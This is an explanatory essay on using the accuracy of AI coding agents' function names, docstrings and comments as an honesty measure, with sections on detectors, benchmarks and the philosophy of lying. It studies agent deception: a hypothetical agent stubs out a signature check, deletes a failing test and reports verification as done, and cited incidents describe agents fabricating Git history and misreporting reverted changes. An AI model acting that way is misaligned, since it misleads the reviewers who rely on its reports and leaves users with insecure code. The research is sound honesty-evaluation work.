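# Truthfulness of Names and Comments as an Honesty Measure for Coding Agents

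## What do names and comments tell the reader of code?

Computers execute source code, and people read it to find out what it does, repair it and build on it. Much of the text in a source file is only for people, including the names of functions and variables, the descriptions at the top of functions and the remarks beside single lines. A programmer can get all of this text wrong and still have a program that runs. AI models now do a good deal of the programming. A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) cite a survey of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that found traces of such agents in 22–29% of them.

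When an agent names or describes a function, it makes a claim that anyone can check against what the function does. Names and comments could therefore serve as a measure of the agent's honesty. For the measure to be useful, people or software must be able to find false names and comments in large amounts of code without too many false alarms. Misdescribing code must also be a sign that the agent deceives people in other matters, not just that it is careless with comments. No published study appears to have tested that link directly, so the evidence on it comes from other kinds of statements that agents make.

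### A function and its claims

A function is a piece of code with a name. It takes some inputs, does something with them and usually hands back a result. Here is a short one in the programming language Python:

```python
def verify_signature(message, signature, public_key):
    """Check the signature cryptographically against the public key.

    Return True if the signature is valid and False if it is not.
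    """
    return True  # the signature matches
```

A digital signature is a string of data that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the message came from that sender and arrived unaltered. A program might do this before it installs an update or accepts a payment. The function above skips the check and only runs `return True`, so it accepts every signature, including forged ones.

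The names a programmer chooses are called identifiers, and here they are `verify_signature` and the three words in brackets after it. Stanford's *Python Style Part 1*, a teaching page, recommends verbs for functions, so that the name describes the action, and nouns for variables, so that the name describes what the variable holds. A reader who knows this convention takes `verify_signature` as a claim that the function verifies a signature, and that claim is false. The names in brackets suggest less strongly that the function uses a message, a signature and a key, but it uses none of them.

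The text between triple quotes is a docstring, a description attached to a function or a whole file of code. In *PEP 257*, the official Python convention for docstrings, Goodger and van Rossum (2001) ask programmers to summarize the function's behaviour and document its inputs, results, side effects and errors. They also want the docstring worded as a command ("Return that") rather than a description ("Returns that"). Readers still take it as an account of what the function does, although a command cannot literally be false, and the convention's list of contents makes sense only on that reading. The docstring above contains three claims. It is correct that a valid signature yields True, but the claims that the check is cryptographic and that an invalid signature yields False are both false.

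The words after the hash sign are an inline comment, a remark on the same line as an instruction. This one is right for a genuine signature and wrong for a forged one. Many comments are harder to judge. *PEP 8* (Van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), the general Python style guide, contrasts two comments on a line that adds one to `x`. It advises against "Increment x", which repeats what the line does, but says "Compensate for border", which gives the reason, is sometimes useful. The second comment is harder to check because the reader has to know about the border as well as read the line.

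In-code text consists of identifiers, docstrings and comments. A mismatch occurs when the code's behaviour makes a statement in that text false.

### What the machine ignores

A missing bracket stops a Python file from running, but a false comment does not, because Python never checks comments against anything. Comments are "ignored by the syntax", according to *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's official language reference. The rules for identifiers concern only spelling. A name may contain letters, digits and underscores, but it may not begin with a digit or be a reserved word such as `return`. A programmer could rename `verify_signature` to `f17` or `delete_all_files` throughout a project, and the program would normally run exactly as before.

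Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, built their experiments on this fact. They replaced the identifiers in a piece of code with neutral or misleading ones and confirmed that nothing else in its structure had changed. They had to leave out some boundary cases, because renaming a function breaks a program that looks it up by name while running. Docstrings are also a partial exception, since Python stores them with the function, where help tools can display them, but it doesn't check whether they are accurate.

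### Who relies on the text

Names and comments matter to people even though the machine ignores them. Van Rossum and colleagues observe in their style guide that programmers read code much more often than they write it, and warn that "comments that contradict the code are worse than no comments." *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes an experiment in which Hofmeister and colleagues timed professional developers as they looked for a defect in a short piece of code. The developers understood the code faster when names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations.

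Names matter most at a distance from the code they describe. Somewhere else in the project there may be a line like this:

```python
if verify_signature(update, signature, key): install(update)
```

A reader of that line sees the name but not the body, so the line looks safe. To find out that it isn't, the reader has to open another file, and few people open every file in a large project.

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, point out that coding agents on large projects must also edit files they have not read in full. In one of their experiments, an agent had to repair a file it could not see. Its repairs passed 8% of the tests on average when it had only the problem report, and 71% when it also had a good description of the file. When the agent could read the file, the description no longer helped. It solved 33 of 58 tasks without a description and 29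 with one, a difference well within chance. These descriptions were separate from the code, unlike docstrings, but the results suggest that false names and comments do the most harm when the reader never looks at the code they describe.

Names also help agents navigate code. Trivedi and Schmitt had an agent work on tidy and untidy versions of the same software. On one task, the tidy version had split two enormous functions into small ones with clear names, and the agent read 35% less text because it could search for the right place by name. They also note that a comment with an instruction to keep a function consistent with another file can change which files an agent edits. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised projects from a well-known benchmark by renaming, reordering and rewriting the code. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points depending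 on the model, and of the disguises tested separately, renaming lowered them the most. Some of the drop probably came from the models no longer recognizing the projects, which are public and were very likely in their training data, rather than from losing the guidance of the names. On tasks newer than the models, success rates held up, though the agents still had to do more work.

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 real working sessions and found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against its documentation. Agents were also less likely to run tests soon after consulting a document. The study covers only separate documentation files and could not observe docstrings, so it gives only a hint about how agents treat text inside code.

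### What an agent does, and what it leaves behind

A test is a small program that calls a piece of code and compares the result with the one its author expects. Tests are central to how agents work. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each action is a tool call, and the agent uses its result to choose the next one. The number of actions varies widely between models. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 on the same 110 tasks.

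When the agent finishes its work, it often opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add its changes to the project's shared code. The pull request contains the changed lines and a description, and other people can review it before accepting it. The description is a work report, which is the agent's account, outside the code, of what it did.

A second record, the transcript or log, lists what the agent did step by step. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions from public projects on GitHub, with about 46 tool calls per session. The logs contain the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. A pull request contains none of this, so it doesn't show which files the agent read, whether it ran the tests, or what it did if they failed.

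Suppose a developer asks for signature checking, but the cryptography library won't install, so the agent writes `return True` to get the rest of the program running. It then writes the docstring above and reports that it has added signature verification. The pull request shows that the docstring is false, but a reviewer needs the transcript, which records the failed installation, to help determine whether the agent made a mistake or lied. Even a complete transcript is limited evidence of what the agent knew. Anthropic explains that when a session grows too long for the model's context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which can omit details. An agent might write `return True` early on and describe the function much later, when the stopgap is still in the saved file but no longer in the model's context.

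### Reading code and running it

There are two basic ways to check the docstring of `verify_signature`. One is to read the function's body. A reader sees at once that the function can never return False, without having to test it on a forged signature. Static analysers, which are programs that examine code without executing it, can do some of this reading too.

Reading gets harder quickly. If the body were `return backend.check(message, signature, public_key)`, the reader would have to find and read `check` too, or trust its name.

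The other way is to run the function and look at the result:

```python
assert verify_signature(order, genuine_signature, key) == True
assert verify_signature(order, forged_signature, key) == False
```

Each line is a test that fails if the two sides differ. The test with the genuine signature passes, but the one with the forged signature fails, which proves the docstring false without any interpretation of the function's body. A project that contained only the test with the genuine signature would pass all its tests, because running code shows only how it behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. Running code also reveals little about how a function gets its answer. A version that only measured the signature's length would pass both tests if the forged signature were too short, and the word "cryptographically" would still be false.

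Trivedi and Schmitt needed both tests and a static analyser to build their pairs of tidy and untidy software. The tests checked that the two versions behaved alike, and the analyser counted violations of its rules for clean code. In one pair, it found 94 violations in the tidy version and 2,825 in the untidy one. Tests of behaviour don't detect most of that difference, and they don't detect a false name either unless somebody first turns the name into an expectation that a test can check.

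### Measuring a detector

Anyone searching thousands of functions for mismatches needs a detector, either a conventional program or another AI model, and needs to know how far to trust it. If 20 of 1,000 functions have a mismatch, the base rate, meaning the share of functions with the fault, is 2%. Suppose the detector flags 50 functions and is right about 15.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 15 of 50, or 0.30. Recall is the share of real mismatches that the detector catches: 15 of 20, or 0.75. A detector can buy recall with precision by flagging almost everything, or the reverse by flagging only the most blatant cases, so researchers often combine the two into one number, F1:

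F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.75 / 1.05 ≈ 0.43

Plain accuracy would be useless here. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 980 functions in 1,000.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The detector in the example raises a false alarm on 35 of the 980 sound functions, about 3.6%. Researchers often test detectors on collections in which half the items are faulty, and on such a collection the same detector would look far better:

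| | 20 mismatches in 1,000 | 500 mismatches in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged | 50 | 393 |
| Correct flags | 15 | 375 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The detector is no better in the right-hand column. It has more mismatches to find and fewer sound functions to trip over.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare agents by flag rate, the share of checked items that the detector marks as mismatched. In the example, the flag rate is 5%, although only 2% of the functions have a mismatch. If a second agent wrote 1,000 functions with 10 mismatches instead of 20, the detector would flag about 43 of them. Halving the mismatches would lower the flag rate only from 5.0% to 4.3%, because most of the original flags were false alarms.

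## When is a false name or comment a lie?

A detector that correctly flags a function shows only that the function's name or description is false. A statement is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believed or had evidence for. The docstring of `verify_signature` is untruthful, but we can't tell from the file alone whether the agent that wrote the docstring was dishonest.

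A true statement can also be a lie on the traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a Jean-Paul Sartre story in which a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by sending them to a cemetery to look for his comrade, who turns out to be hiding there. An agent could likewise describe the signature check while believing it had left the check out, and be right by luck because a library it called rejects forgeries. A tool that detects mismatches between descriptions and code would miss this lie.

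Under that definition, a person lies when they make a statement to another person that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The statement may be addressed to a general audience, such as the readers of a magazine or, presumably, of a source file. Honest mistakes are not lies. Only statements can be lies, so it matters which parts of a source file are statements.

### Which text can be false

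Suppose an agent puts these comments above a function that checks signatures:

```python
# Returns False for a forged signature.
# Skips the cache because keys change every hour.
# TODO: add the cryptographic check before release.
# Warning: very slow for messages over 10 MB.
```

The remark about forged signatures describes behaviour, and anyone can check it by reading the function or running it.

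The comment about the cache gives a reason that involves two claims. The first is that keys change every hour, which may be a fact about a server that the file never mentions. The second is that the agent skipped the cache for this reason, and only the record of the agent's work can provide evidence about that. The code's behaviour refutes neither claim, so a false reason often isn't a mismatch, though it can be a lie.

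Programmers use TODO to mark unfinished work, and the note after it is close to a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, which follows the philosopher J. L. Austin, a promise isn't false when the speaker makes it, but it is insincere if the speaker doesn't mean to keep it. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the ways language models mislead people, accordingly lists false promises only under deception that serves a goal. An agent whose session ends with the task usually won't come back, so its TODO is better read as advice to whoever works on the file next. A TODO above `verify_signature` would also correctly imply that the check is missing, which would undo much of the harm of `return True`.

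A warning includes a factual claim, such as that a function is slow on large messages, which a timing test can check. It should also concern a real risk to the reader. In a program that only ever handles short messages, the warning about large ones would be true but irrelevant.

A name isn't a sentence, so what it claims depends on convention. *IDEAL* (2021), which describes a tool for judging names, states some of these conventions as rules. A function whose name starts with `get` should return something, and one that starts with `is` should return True or False. One that starts with a word for validation should either return a result or raise an error. *Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a study of code in documents that mix programs with text and results, found a function named `get_prediction` that returns nothing and one named `play_separated_track` that returns an array of data,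 although "play" suggests sound.

`verify_signature` would satisfy the rule for validation because it returns something. But programmers also expect a function named "verify" to return a result that depends on the signature, which the rule doesn't require. A vaguer name such as `process_data` implies less about what the function does, so it is hard to call it a lie.

### Four histories of the same function

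Four quite different courses of events could leave `verify_signature` exactly as it stands.

Perhaps the agent wrongly believed that the library that loads updates had already rejected any forgeries, so every signature reaching this function was genuine and `return True` was correct. In that case, the docstring is an honest mistake.

A comment can also become false because the code changed later. Suppose a function calls a cryptography library and its docstring is accurate, until somebody replaces the body with `return True` to make the tests run faster and leaves the docstring alone. The agent that wrote the docstring said nothing false. Whoever changed the body wrote no false sentence either, but if they noticed the docstring, they let readers go on believing it.

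The docstring may also describe a plan. The agent may have written it first, put in `return True` as a placeholder, moved on to other files and never come back. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a related habit among AI researchers, which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's describes as naming things after what one would like the program to do. A placeholder deceives nobody while the agent is still drafting, but the docstring's claim reaches readers when the agent opens the pull request. If the placeholder is no longer in the agent's context by then, the agent has been careless, but if the agent can still see it, leaving the docstring unchanged is closer to concealment.

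Finally, the agent may have known that the signature check was missing and hidden this. When the cryptography library wouldn't install, it wrote `return True`, saw a test with a forged signature fail, deleted the test, and described the function as if it checked signatures.

Shi and colleagues make the same point about a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the information, it may agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have a goal that the user's false belief serves. They conclude that these cases differ in the best-supported explanation of why the output misleads, not in the output itself. For code, that explanation has to come from the record of the work.

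| History | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent's reasoning contains the mistaken belief about the library, and it saw no failed test with a forged signature |
| Later change | An older version of the file has a working check, and a later edit touches only the body |
| Abandoned plan | The docstring comes before any attempt at the body, and the agent's notes list the check as work to do |
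| Concealment | A failed installation or test comes before the docstring, and the agent mentions it nowhere in the code or its work report |

Version history is the best evidence of a later change. Git, the most common system for recording it, stores each saved version of a project with its author and date. But if an agent rewrites a function five times before saving a version, Git records only the final state, and the order of the edits can be found only in the transcript. An investigator also has to get the history directly from Git, not from the agent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists an incident in which an agent made up a Git history to deflect blame after its change had caused a crash, and another in which an agent repeatedly claimed to have undone a change that was still in place.

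A failed test is evidence that an agent knew its code was wrong only if the agent saw the test fail. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, gives each coding task some tests that the agent can see and others that only the evaluators can see. If `verify_signature` fails a hidden test, the code is wrong, but the failure doesn't show what the agent believed.

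The agent's written reasoning can be the most direct evidence of a lie. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, call a model's behaviour deceptive when its reasoning agrees with its belief but its final output contradicts that belief. A transcript in which the agent writes "the check is still missing" and then produces a docstring that describes the check as present would fit that description. The absence of such a line doesn't show that the agent was honest, because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its output.

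### Asking the agent what it believes

When the transcript doesn't show what the agent believed, one could try asking it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built an honesty test on this idea in *The MASK Benchmark*. They complain that many supposed honesty tests only measure how much a model knows, so a better-informed model looks more honest. MASK therefore separates the truth (T), the model's belief (B) and its statement (S).

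Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, for instance whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement, and yields S. To find B, the researchers ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions to see whether the answers hang together. Another language model reduces every reply to a definite answer, and a program compares them:

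- S ≠ B: the model lied.
- B ≠ T: the model was mistaken.

In MASK, a model can lie whether or not its beliefs are factually correct. If its neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records no belief and counts nothing it says on the matter as a lie. Evasive answers don't count as lies either. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. They also took GPT-4o out of the pressured situation and asked whether it had just lied, and its answers matched MASK's verdict 83.6% of the time. The method works fairly well, but disagreement in one of every six or seven cases is a lot when the verdict is an accusation of lying.

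For code, the docstring would be S and the function's actual behaviour T. To get B, one could show the function to the same model in a fresh session, with the docstring and comments removed and the names made neutral so that they can't suggest the answer. One could then ask a neutral question, such as whether any input makes the function return False, and check for consistency with a related question, such as what it returns when the second input is empty.

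The test gives the same result for all four histories. Any competent model that sees `return True` will answer that the function never returns False, which contradicts the docstring, whether the agent lied, forgot or wrote the docstring when the code was different. A model keeps its belief about the poverty rate from one session to the next, but its belief about a function comes from the files and error messages of one session, which a fresh session lacks. The test does show whether the model can read the code correctly. If it can't, the agent probably misunderstood the code. Otherwise, the investigator has ruled out only that the code was too hard for the model.

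A closer equivalent would be to copy the original session up to the moment when the agent wrote the docstring and ask the neutral question there. The copy would contain the same files and failures. The question might still make the agent re-examine the code and form a belief it didn't have before.

MASK also simplifies the question of intent. Ren and colleagues don't check for intent case by case, because a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody in the situations they use. But an ordinary request to add signature checking doesn't pressure the agent to lie, so a docstring that doesn't match what the agent believes may just be sloppy.

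### Judging the statement against the record

In one group of examples, MASK puts the relevant facts in the model's instructions and then checks whether the model misstates them, so it doesn't need to ask what the model believes. Coding agents are usually in a similar position, since their transcripts contain the facts about their work.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind for work reports. An agent overclaims if its final response asserts something that evidence in its own context contradicts, for example that it has read a file it never opened. Applying this definition doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions. Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but they also decide cases by comparing what the agent says or does with the information it had. Shi and colleagues use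 the broadest of the three definitions. They call any output deceptive if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever the cause, so even a misunderstanding counts if the agent has it repeatedly.

If we test `verify_signature` against the record of the agent's work, the agent that concealed its failure lied, because the failed installation and the failed test contradict the docstring. By this test, an agent did not lie if somebody else changed its code later. If the agent abandoned a plan to replace a placeholder, the verdict depends on whether the placeholder was still in its context when it submitted the work.

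It is harder to judge whether a docstring is a lie than whether a work report is. If an agent claims to have read a file, one can check its record to see whether it opened the file. A docstring describes code that the agent has just written, and that code is itself part of the record. If the code counts as evidence the agent had, every false docstring about its own function contradicts the record, and the test measures only whether docstrings are true, not whether the agent is honest. If the code doesn't count, an agent can write `return True`, describe it as a cryptographic check, and avoid being judged dishonest by never testing the function.

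A sensible measure counts error messages, failed tests and the agent's own remarks as the agent's evidence in every case, but counts the code only where the model reads it correctly in a fresh session. A misdescribed `return True` would then count against the agent, but a subtle bug in two hundred lines of arithmetic would not. This measure still flags some agents that forgot the evidence, as well as those that lied. It is fair to call an agent dishonest when it describes its work in a way that its own evidence contradicts, but the word "lie" should be reserved for cases with signs of concealment, such as a deleted test.

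Some philosophers think a person can lie without intending to deceive. Under Thomas Carson's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a speaker lies by making a false statement without believing it, in a setting where making the statement amounts to guaranteeing its truth. A docstring in a finished pull request looks like such a setting. But the definition also covers a speaker who has no belief either way, so an agent that wrote a false docstring without ever considering whether it was true would count as lying.

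### Does a name assert anything?

All these tests assume that a writer makes a claim, and is responsible for it, when choosing a name or writing a comment. There is a serious argument that a name is a label and the reader supplies the claim. McDermott objected to researchers who called the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he warned that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", and advised him to call the loop G0034 and see whether it still impressed anyone. *Truly Part of You* describes the same test and says that there is nothing inside a program's HAPPINESS node except a suggestive English word.

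Marsili (2024) gives the objection a more formal basis in *The definition of assertion*. He argues that to assert a proposition, a speaker must explicitly present it as true as well as commit to it. The name `verify_signature` is a verb and a noun, and it doesn't explicitly present a proposition.

A language model may also produce a name out of habit. Functions that take a message, a signature and a public key tend to have names like `verify_signature`, so a model trained on a lot of such code may use that name whatever the body does. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, review deeper objections to the idea that chatbots assert anything. Assertion seems to require beliefs and intentions, which chatbots may lack. Some philosophers add that to assert something, a speaker must have something to lose if people stop trusting it.

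One argument for treating names as assertions is that people often assert things in less than a sentence. Someone who points at a man and says "John's father" has told the listener who he is. The word "WOMEN" on a restroom door is a conventional sign, and so is a function name. On one influential theory, to assert something is to take on a duty to defend it when challenged or else withdraw it. Code review works much like this. If a reviewer objects that `verify_signature` verifies nothing, the agent has to repair the function, rename it or explain itself. On whether a machine can assert things, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) cites the example of an airport loudspeaker. If an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, it's hard to see why the same announcement from a computer wouldn't be one too, and passengers learn as much from either.

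Williams and Bayne take the middle position that chatbots make proto-assertions, as a toddler does when she answers "zoo!" to a question about her day. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires and only part of others. Williams and Bayne reject the alternative that a chatbot merely speaks for somebody else, partly because it is usually unclear who that would be. It is often clearer for coding agents, because a developer accepts the pull request and adds the code to the project. Readers can then hold the developer responsible, but that doesn't show whether the agent was honest, and the developer may never have read the function.

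These objections apply much less to docstrings than to names, because a docstring consists of sentences written to inform the reader. The worry about habit applies to both, but experiments could address it. Researchers could give an agent the same task twice, once with a cryptography library that installs and once with one that doesn't. If the agent writes `verify_signature` and the usual docstring when the check works, but `accept_any_signature` or "placeholder" when it doesn't, its text depends on what it has found out, so a false description is some evidence about its honesty. If it writes the same words both times, they are evidence of habit. Until researchers show that an agent's names change in this way, a false name alone should be treated as weak evidence.

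### Silence and half-truths

Suppose the agent had shortened the docstring to "Return True if the signature is valid." This is true of a function that always returns True. But readers would conclude that the function returns False for an invalid signature, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention validity. Philosophers call it paltering when someone makes a true statement in order to mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition Mary hasn't lied, though she has tried to deceive John.

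The agent could also have written no docstring at all. Under the traditional definition, that wouldn't be a lie, because a lie requires a statement, but many philosophers accept that people can deceive by keeping quiet. MASK leaves omissions out. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its developers explain that it records omissions as evasion, although omissions still manipulate what the user believes. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them test for false statements, but only 18% test for omissions and only three touch on true statements that mislead. Even with a full record, these cases are hard to judge. Xu and colleagues found 97% agreement between their AI judge and human volunteers on 100 cases, and the disagreements were mainly about implicit concealment.

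Shi and colleagues point out that a test for omission has to specify what the speaker should have said. The Python docstring convention lists what a docstring should include, while most conversation has no such list. A docstring for `verify_signature` that doesn't mention that the function accepts forgeries omits the most important fact about its results. Nobody expects a two-word name to contain that much, so leaving something out of a name is rarely a fault.

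## How can software find comments that contradict the code?

A reader can spot the mismatch between `verify_signature` and its docstring in seconds, but a large project has thousands of functions. Software can check them without running the program. It has to interpret each comment, work out what the code does, and compare the two. Until 2007, compilers and static analysers almost always skipped comments.

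### Comments as rules

*iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) presented the first tool to check comments written in ordinary English against code. No software at the time could understand arbitrary sentences, so the tool was limited to comments that state a rule about locks or function calls. A lock lets only one part of a program work on shared data at a time, and code that accesses the data without holding the lock can corrupt it.

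One function in the Linux operating system had the comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" above it. iComment processed such comments in four steps:

1. It collected sentences in which "lock" appeared with a related word such as "hold" or "acquire".
2. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on several hundred hand-labelled comments, matched each sentence to one of twelve templates. The template here was that a program must claim lock R before entering function F.
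3. The tool filled in R and F by analysing the sentence's grammar and the neighbouring code.
4. A static analyser followed the possible paths through the program and reported any path that broke the rule.

It found another function that called the first one without taking the lock. The Linux developers confirmed and fixed the bug.

iComment extracted 1,832 rules from Linux and three other large projects and reported 98 violations. Tan and colleagues judged 60 of them to be real, a precision of about 0.61. They attributed 33 to bugs in the code and 27 to bad comments, and developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by the time of publication. To tell bugs from bad comments, they looked at how the rest of the program behaved. If more than about 80% of the relevant places obeyed a rule, they presumed that the rule was right and the exceptions were bugs.

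So in more than half of these cases, the comment was probably right and the code wrong. The same can happen when an agent writes both, and its comment may sincerely describe the code it meant to write.

iComment would have missed the docstring of `verify_signature`. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out comments that explain the code next to them, because such comments usually agree with the code and are less likely to lead other programmers into errors when they don't. But an agent's docstring for its own function is a comment of just this kind, and people who call the function from another file may read nothing else about it.

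Many later tools also stick to narrow topics. @tComment, from 2012, tests what documentation claims about missing values. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) credit two recent tools with a precision above 0.95. One checks constraints that link several inputs of a Python function, and the other checks limits such as number ranges in Rust. *We Must Have Missed This Comment* (2026) deals with Linux comments that refer to functions by outdated names. Such tools are reliable because they look for so little, but a tool that only checks number ranges can't detect that a signature check is missing.

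### Watching the edit

A more general approach is to train a neural network on examples to recognize contradictions. Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020) did this for the documentation of Java functions in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*. They observed that comments mostly become inaccurate when somebody changes the code and forgets to update the comment. The best time to check is therefore just before the change enters the project, which they call just-in-time detection. Post hoc detection checks code that is already in the project, without knowing how it was changed.

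Suppose a developer makes this edit, where a minus sign marks the old line and a plus sign the new one:

```diff
 def verify_signature(message, signature, public_key):
     """Return True if the signature is valid and False if it is not."""
-    return backend.check(message, signature, public_key)
+    return True
```

A just-in-time detector takes the old code, the new code and the old comment, and predicts whether the comment is now wrong. A program first merges the two versions of the code into one sequence and labels each part as kept, inserted, deleted or replaced. A neural network then turns the comment and the labelled sequence into lists of numbers. For each word of the comment, it calculates how much weight to give each part of the sequence, so it could learn to connect "valid" with the deleted call to `check`. It then uses the combined result to produce a yes or no.

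Many code edits leave a comment true. In one example from Panthaplackel and colleagues, a comment described an input as the key to look up, which was still true after the input's type changed. In another, a function that had returned an array began to return a set, which made its documentation false.

Software finds contradictory comments much more accurately when it can see how the code was edited. A crude rule that flags a comment whenever it shares a word with deleted code reached an F1 of 0.68. Panthaplackel and colleagues designed three far more sophisticated post hoc networks, which don't see the edit, and these reached only 0.66 to 0.67. The best just-in-time network, which uses the edit, reached 0.81. The top score on a smaller set of 300 examples that one of the researchers had checked by hand was 0.87.

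### Where the labels come from

A network like this needs tens of thousands of labelled examples, too many for people to label by hand. Panthaplackel and colleagues derived the labels from the version histories of 1,518 Java projects. They collected changes in which a developer had modified a function. If the developer had also changed the comment, they assumed the new code made the old comment false and labelled the two inconsistent. If the developer had left the comment alone, they assumed it was still true and labelled the pair consistent.

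Both assumptions often fail, because developers edit comments that were never false and forget to update false ones. Panthaplackel and colleagues found, when preparing their hand-checked set, that 26–28% of the "inconsistent" examples and 8–12% of the "consistent" ones were mislabelled or unusable. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISolver*, examined 600 "inconsistent" examples from the same data and found no contradiction in 274 (46%). In 219 of these, the developer had only added or removed information. In the rest, the developer had corrected spelling, changed capitalization or reworded the comment.

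*Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, a later paper by Rong, Yu and colleagues, illustrates its training data with a comment labeled "inconsistent". The corrected version differs only in the spelling of "ether" and "JSONArry". A detector trained on such examples learns partly to predict whether a developer would make minor edits to the comment.

Even perfect labels would be of limited use for measuring honesty. Each "inconsistent" example pairs new code with the old comment that the developer replaced, simulating a case where the developer forgot to update it. The old comment was presumably true when somebody wrote it. Of the four histories that could have produced `verify_signature`, the data covers only the one in which the code changed later. When an agent writes `return True` and a false docstring in the same edit, the docstring was never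 true, and there is no older version of the function to compare with. If somebody later edits the function without noticing the false docstring, the labelling rule counts the pair as consistent.

The collection also makes detectors look more precise than they would be in use. Only 21,218 of the 182,701 examples, about 12%, were labeled "inconsistent", so Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded most of the others to balance the two labels. On the balanced set, the network with the F1 of 0.81 had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.78. At the same false-alarm rate, its precision on the original mix would be about 0.40.

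### Higher scores on the same examples

Researchers now call this collection JITDATA, and much of the later work uses it for training and testing. Rong and colleagues built C4RLLaMA by fine-tuning (further training) CodeLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on these examples. C4RLLaMA also rewrites the comments it flags, and human judges accepted 56% of the new versions in one of its two modes and 65% in the other. Fine-tuning made a large difference. When Rong and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 whether an edit had made a comment wrong, it caught 98.8% of the inconsistent examples, but its precision was 51.5%, close to the 50% that a detector would get by flagging every example in an evenly split set.

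Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates and trivial edits from JITDATA and had three large language models vote on whether the remaining contradictions were real. This left 22,360 examples, called CCIBench. Their own system, CCISolver, uses a small network to find contradictions and a large language model only to repair them, which reduces its running time by about 36%.

Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2026), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, went back to the structure of the edit. Like earlier systems, theirs labels each part of the code as added, deleted, replaced or kept. It also presents the old fragments and the new fragments to the network separately, so that the network can compare the comment with each. They report these F1 scores:

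| System | JITDATA | CCIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Panthaplackel and colleagues | 0.820 | 0.872 |
| C4RLLaMA | 0.852 | 0.887 |
| CCISolver | 0.862 | 0.895 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.909 | 0.934 |

The network of Nguyen and colleagues has 110 million parameters, but it also beat three models with about 7 billion parameters each that they had fine-tuned on the same examples. The best of those three models scored 0.885 on CCIBench. Most of the gain came from the structured edits. Leaving them out lowered the score on JITDATA from 0.909 to 0.878, while leaving out a special training technique barely lowered it. But the method needs an edit to examine, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the comment was true before the edit. CCIBench doesn't test that assumption, because removing wrong labels adds no comments that were false from the start.

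High scores on these examples may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary code. Xu, Wahab and colleagues ran C4RLLaMA in its post hoc mode on 500 unmodified Java functions from popular projects, and it flagged all 500. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 8% of the flags pointed to a real error in the documentation, compared with 83% in a sample from JITDATA judged by the same standard. They blame the training data, whose inconsistent pairs are artificial, combining code and comments that never existed together in any project. They didn't test the just-in-time systems this way because those need an edit as input.

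### False or merely incomplete

General-purpose language models also flag far too many functions as inconsistent with their documentation. Xu, Wahab and colleagues collected 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. When they asked Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to find inconsistencies, it flagged 90–97% of the functions, depending on the language and the wording of the request. GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%.

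Much of the problem is that documentation is shorter than code. A two-sentence description of a forty-line function has to leave out most of what the function does, and the models reported these omissions as inconsistencies.

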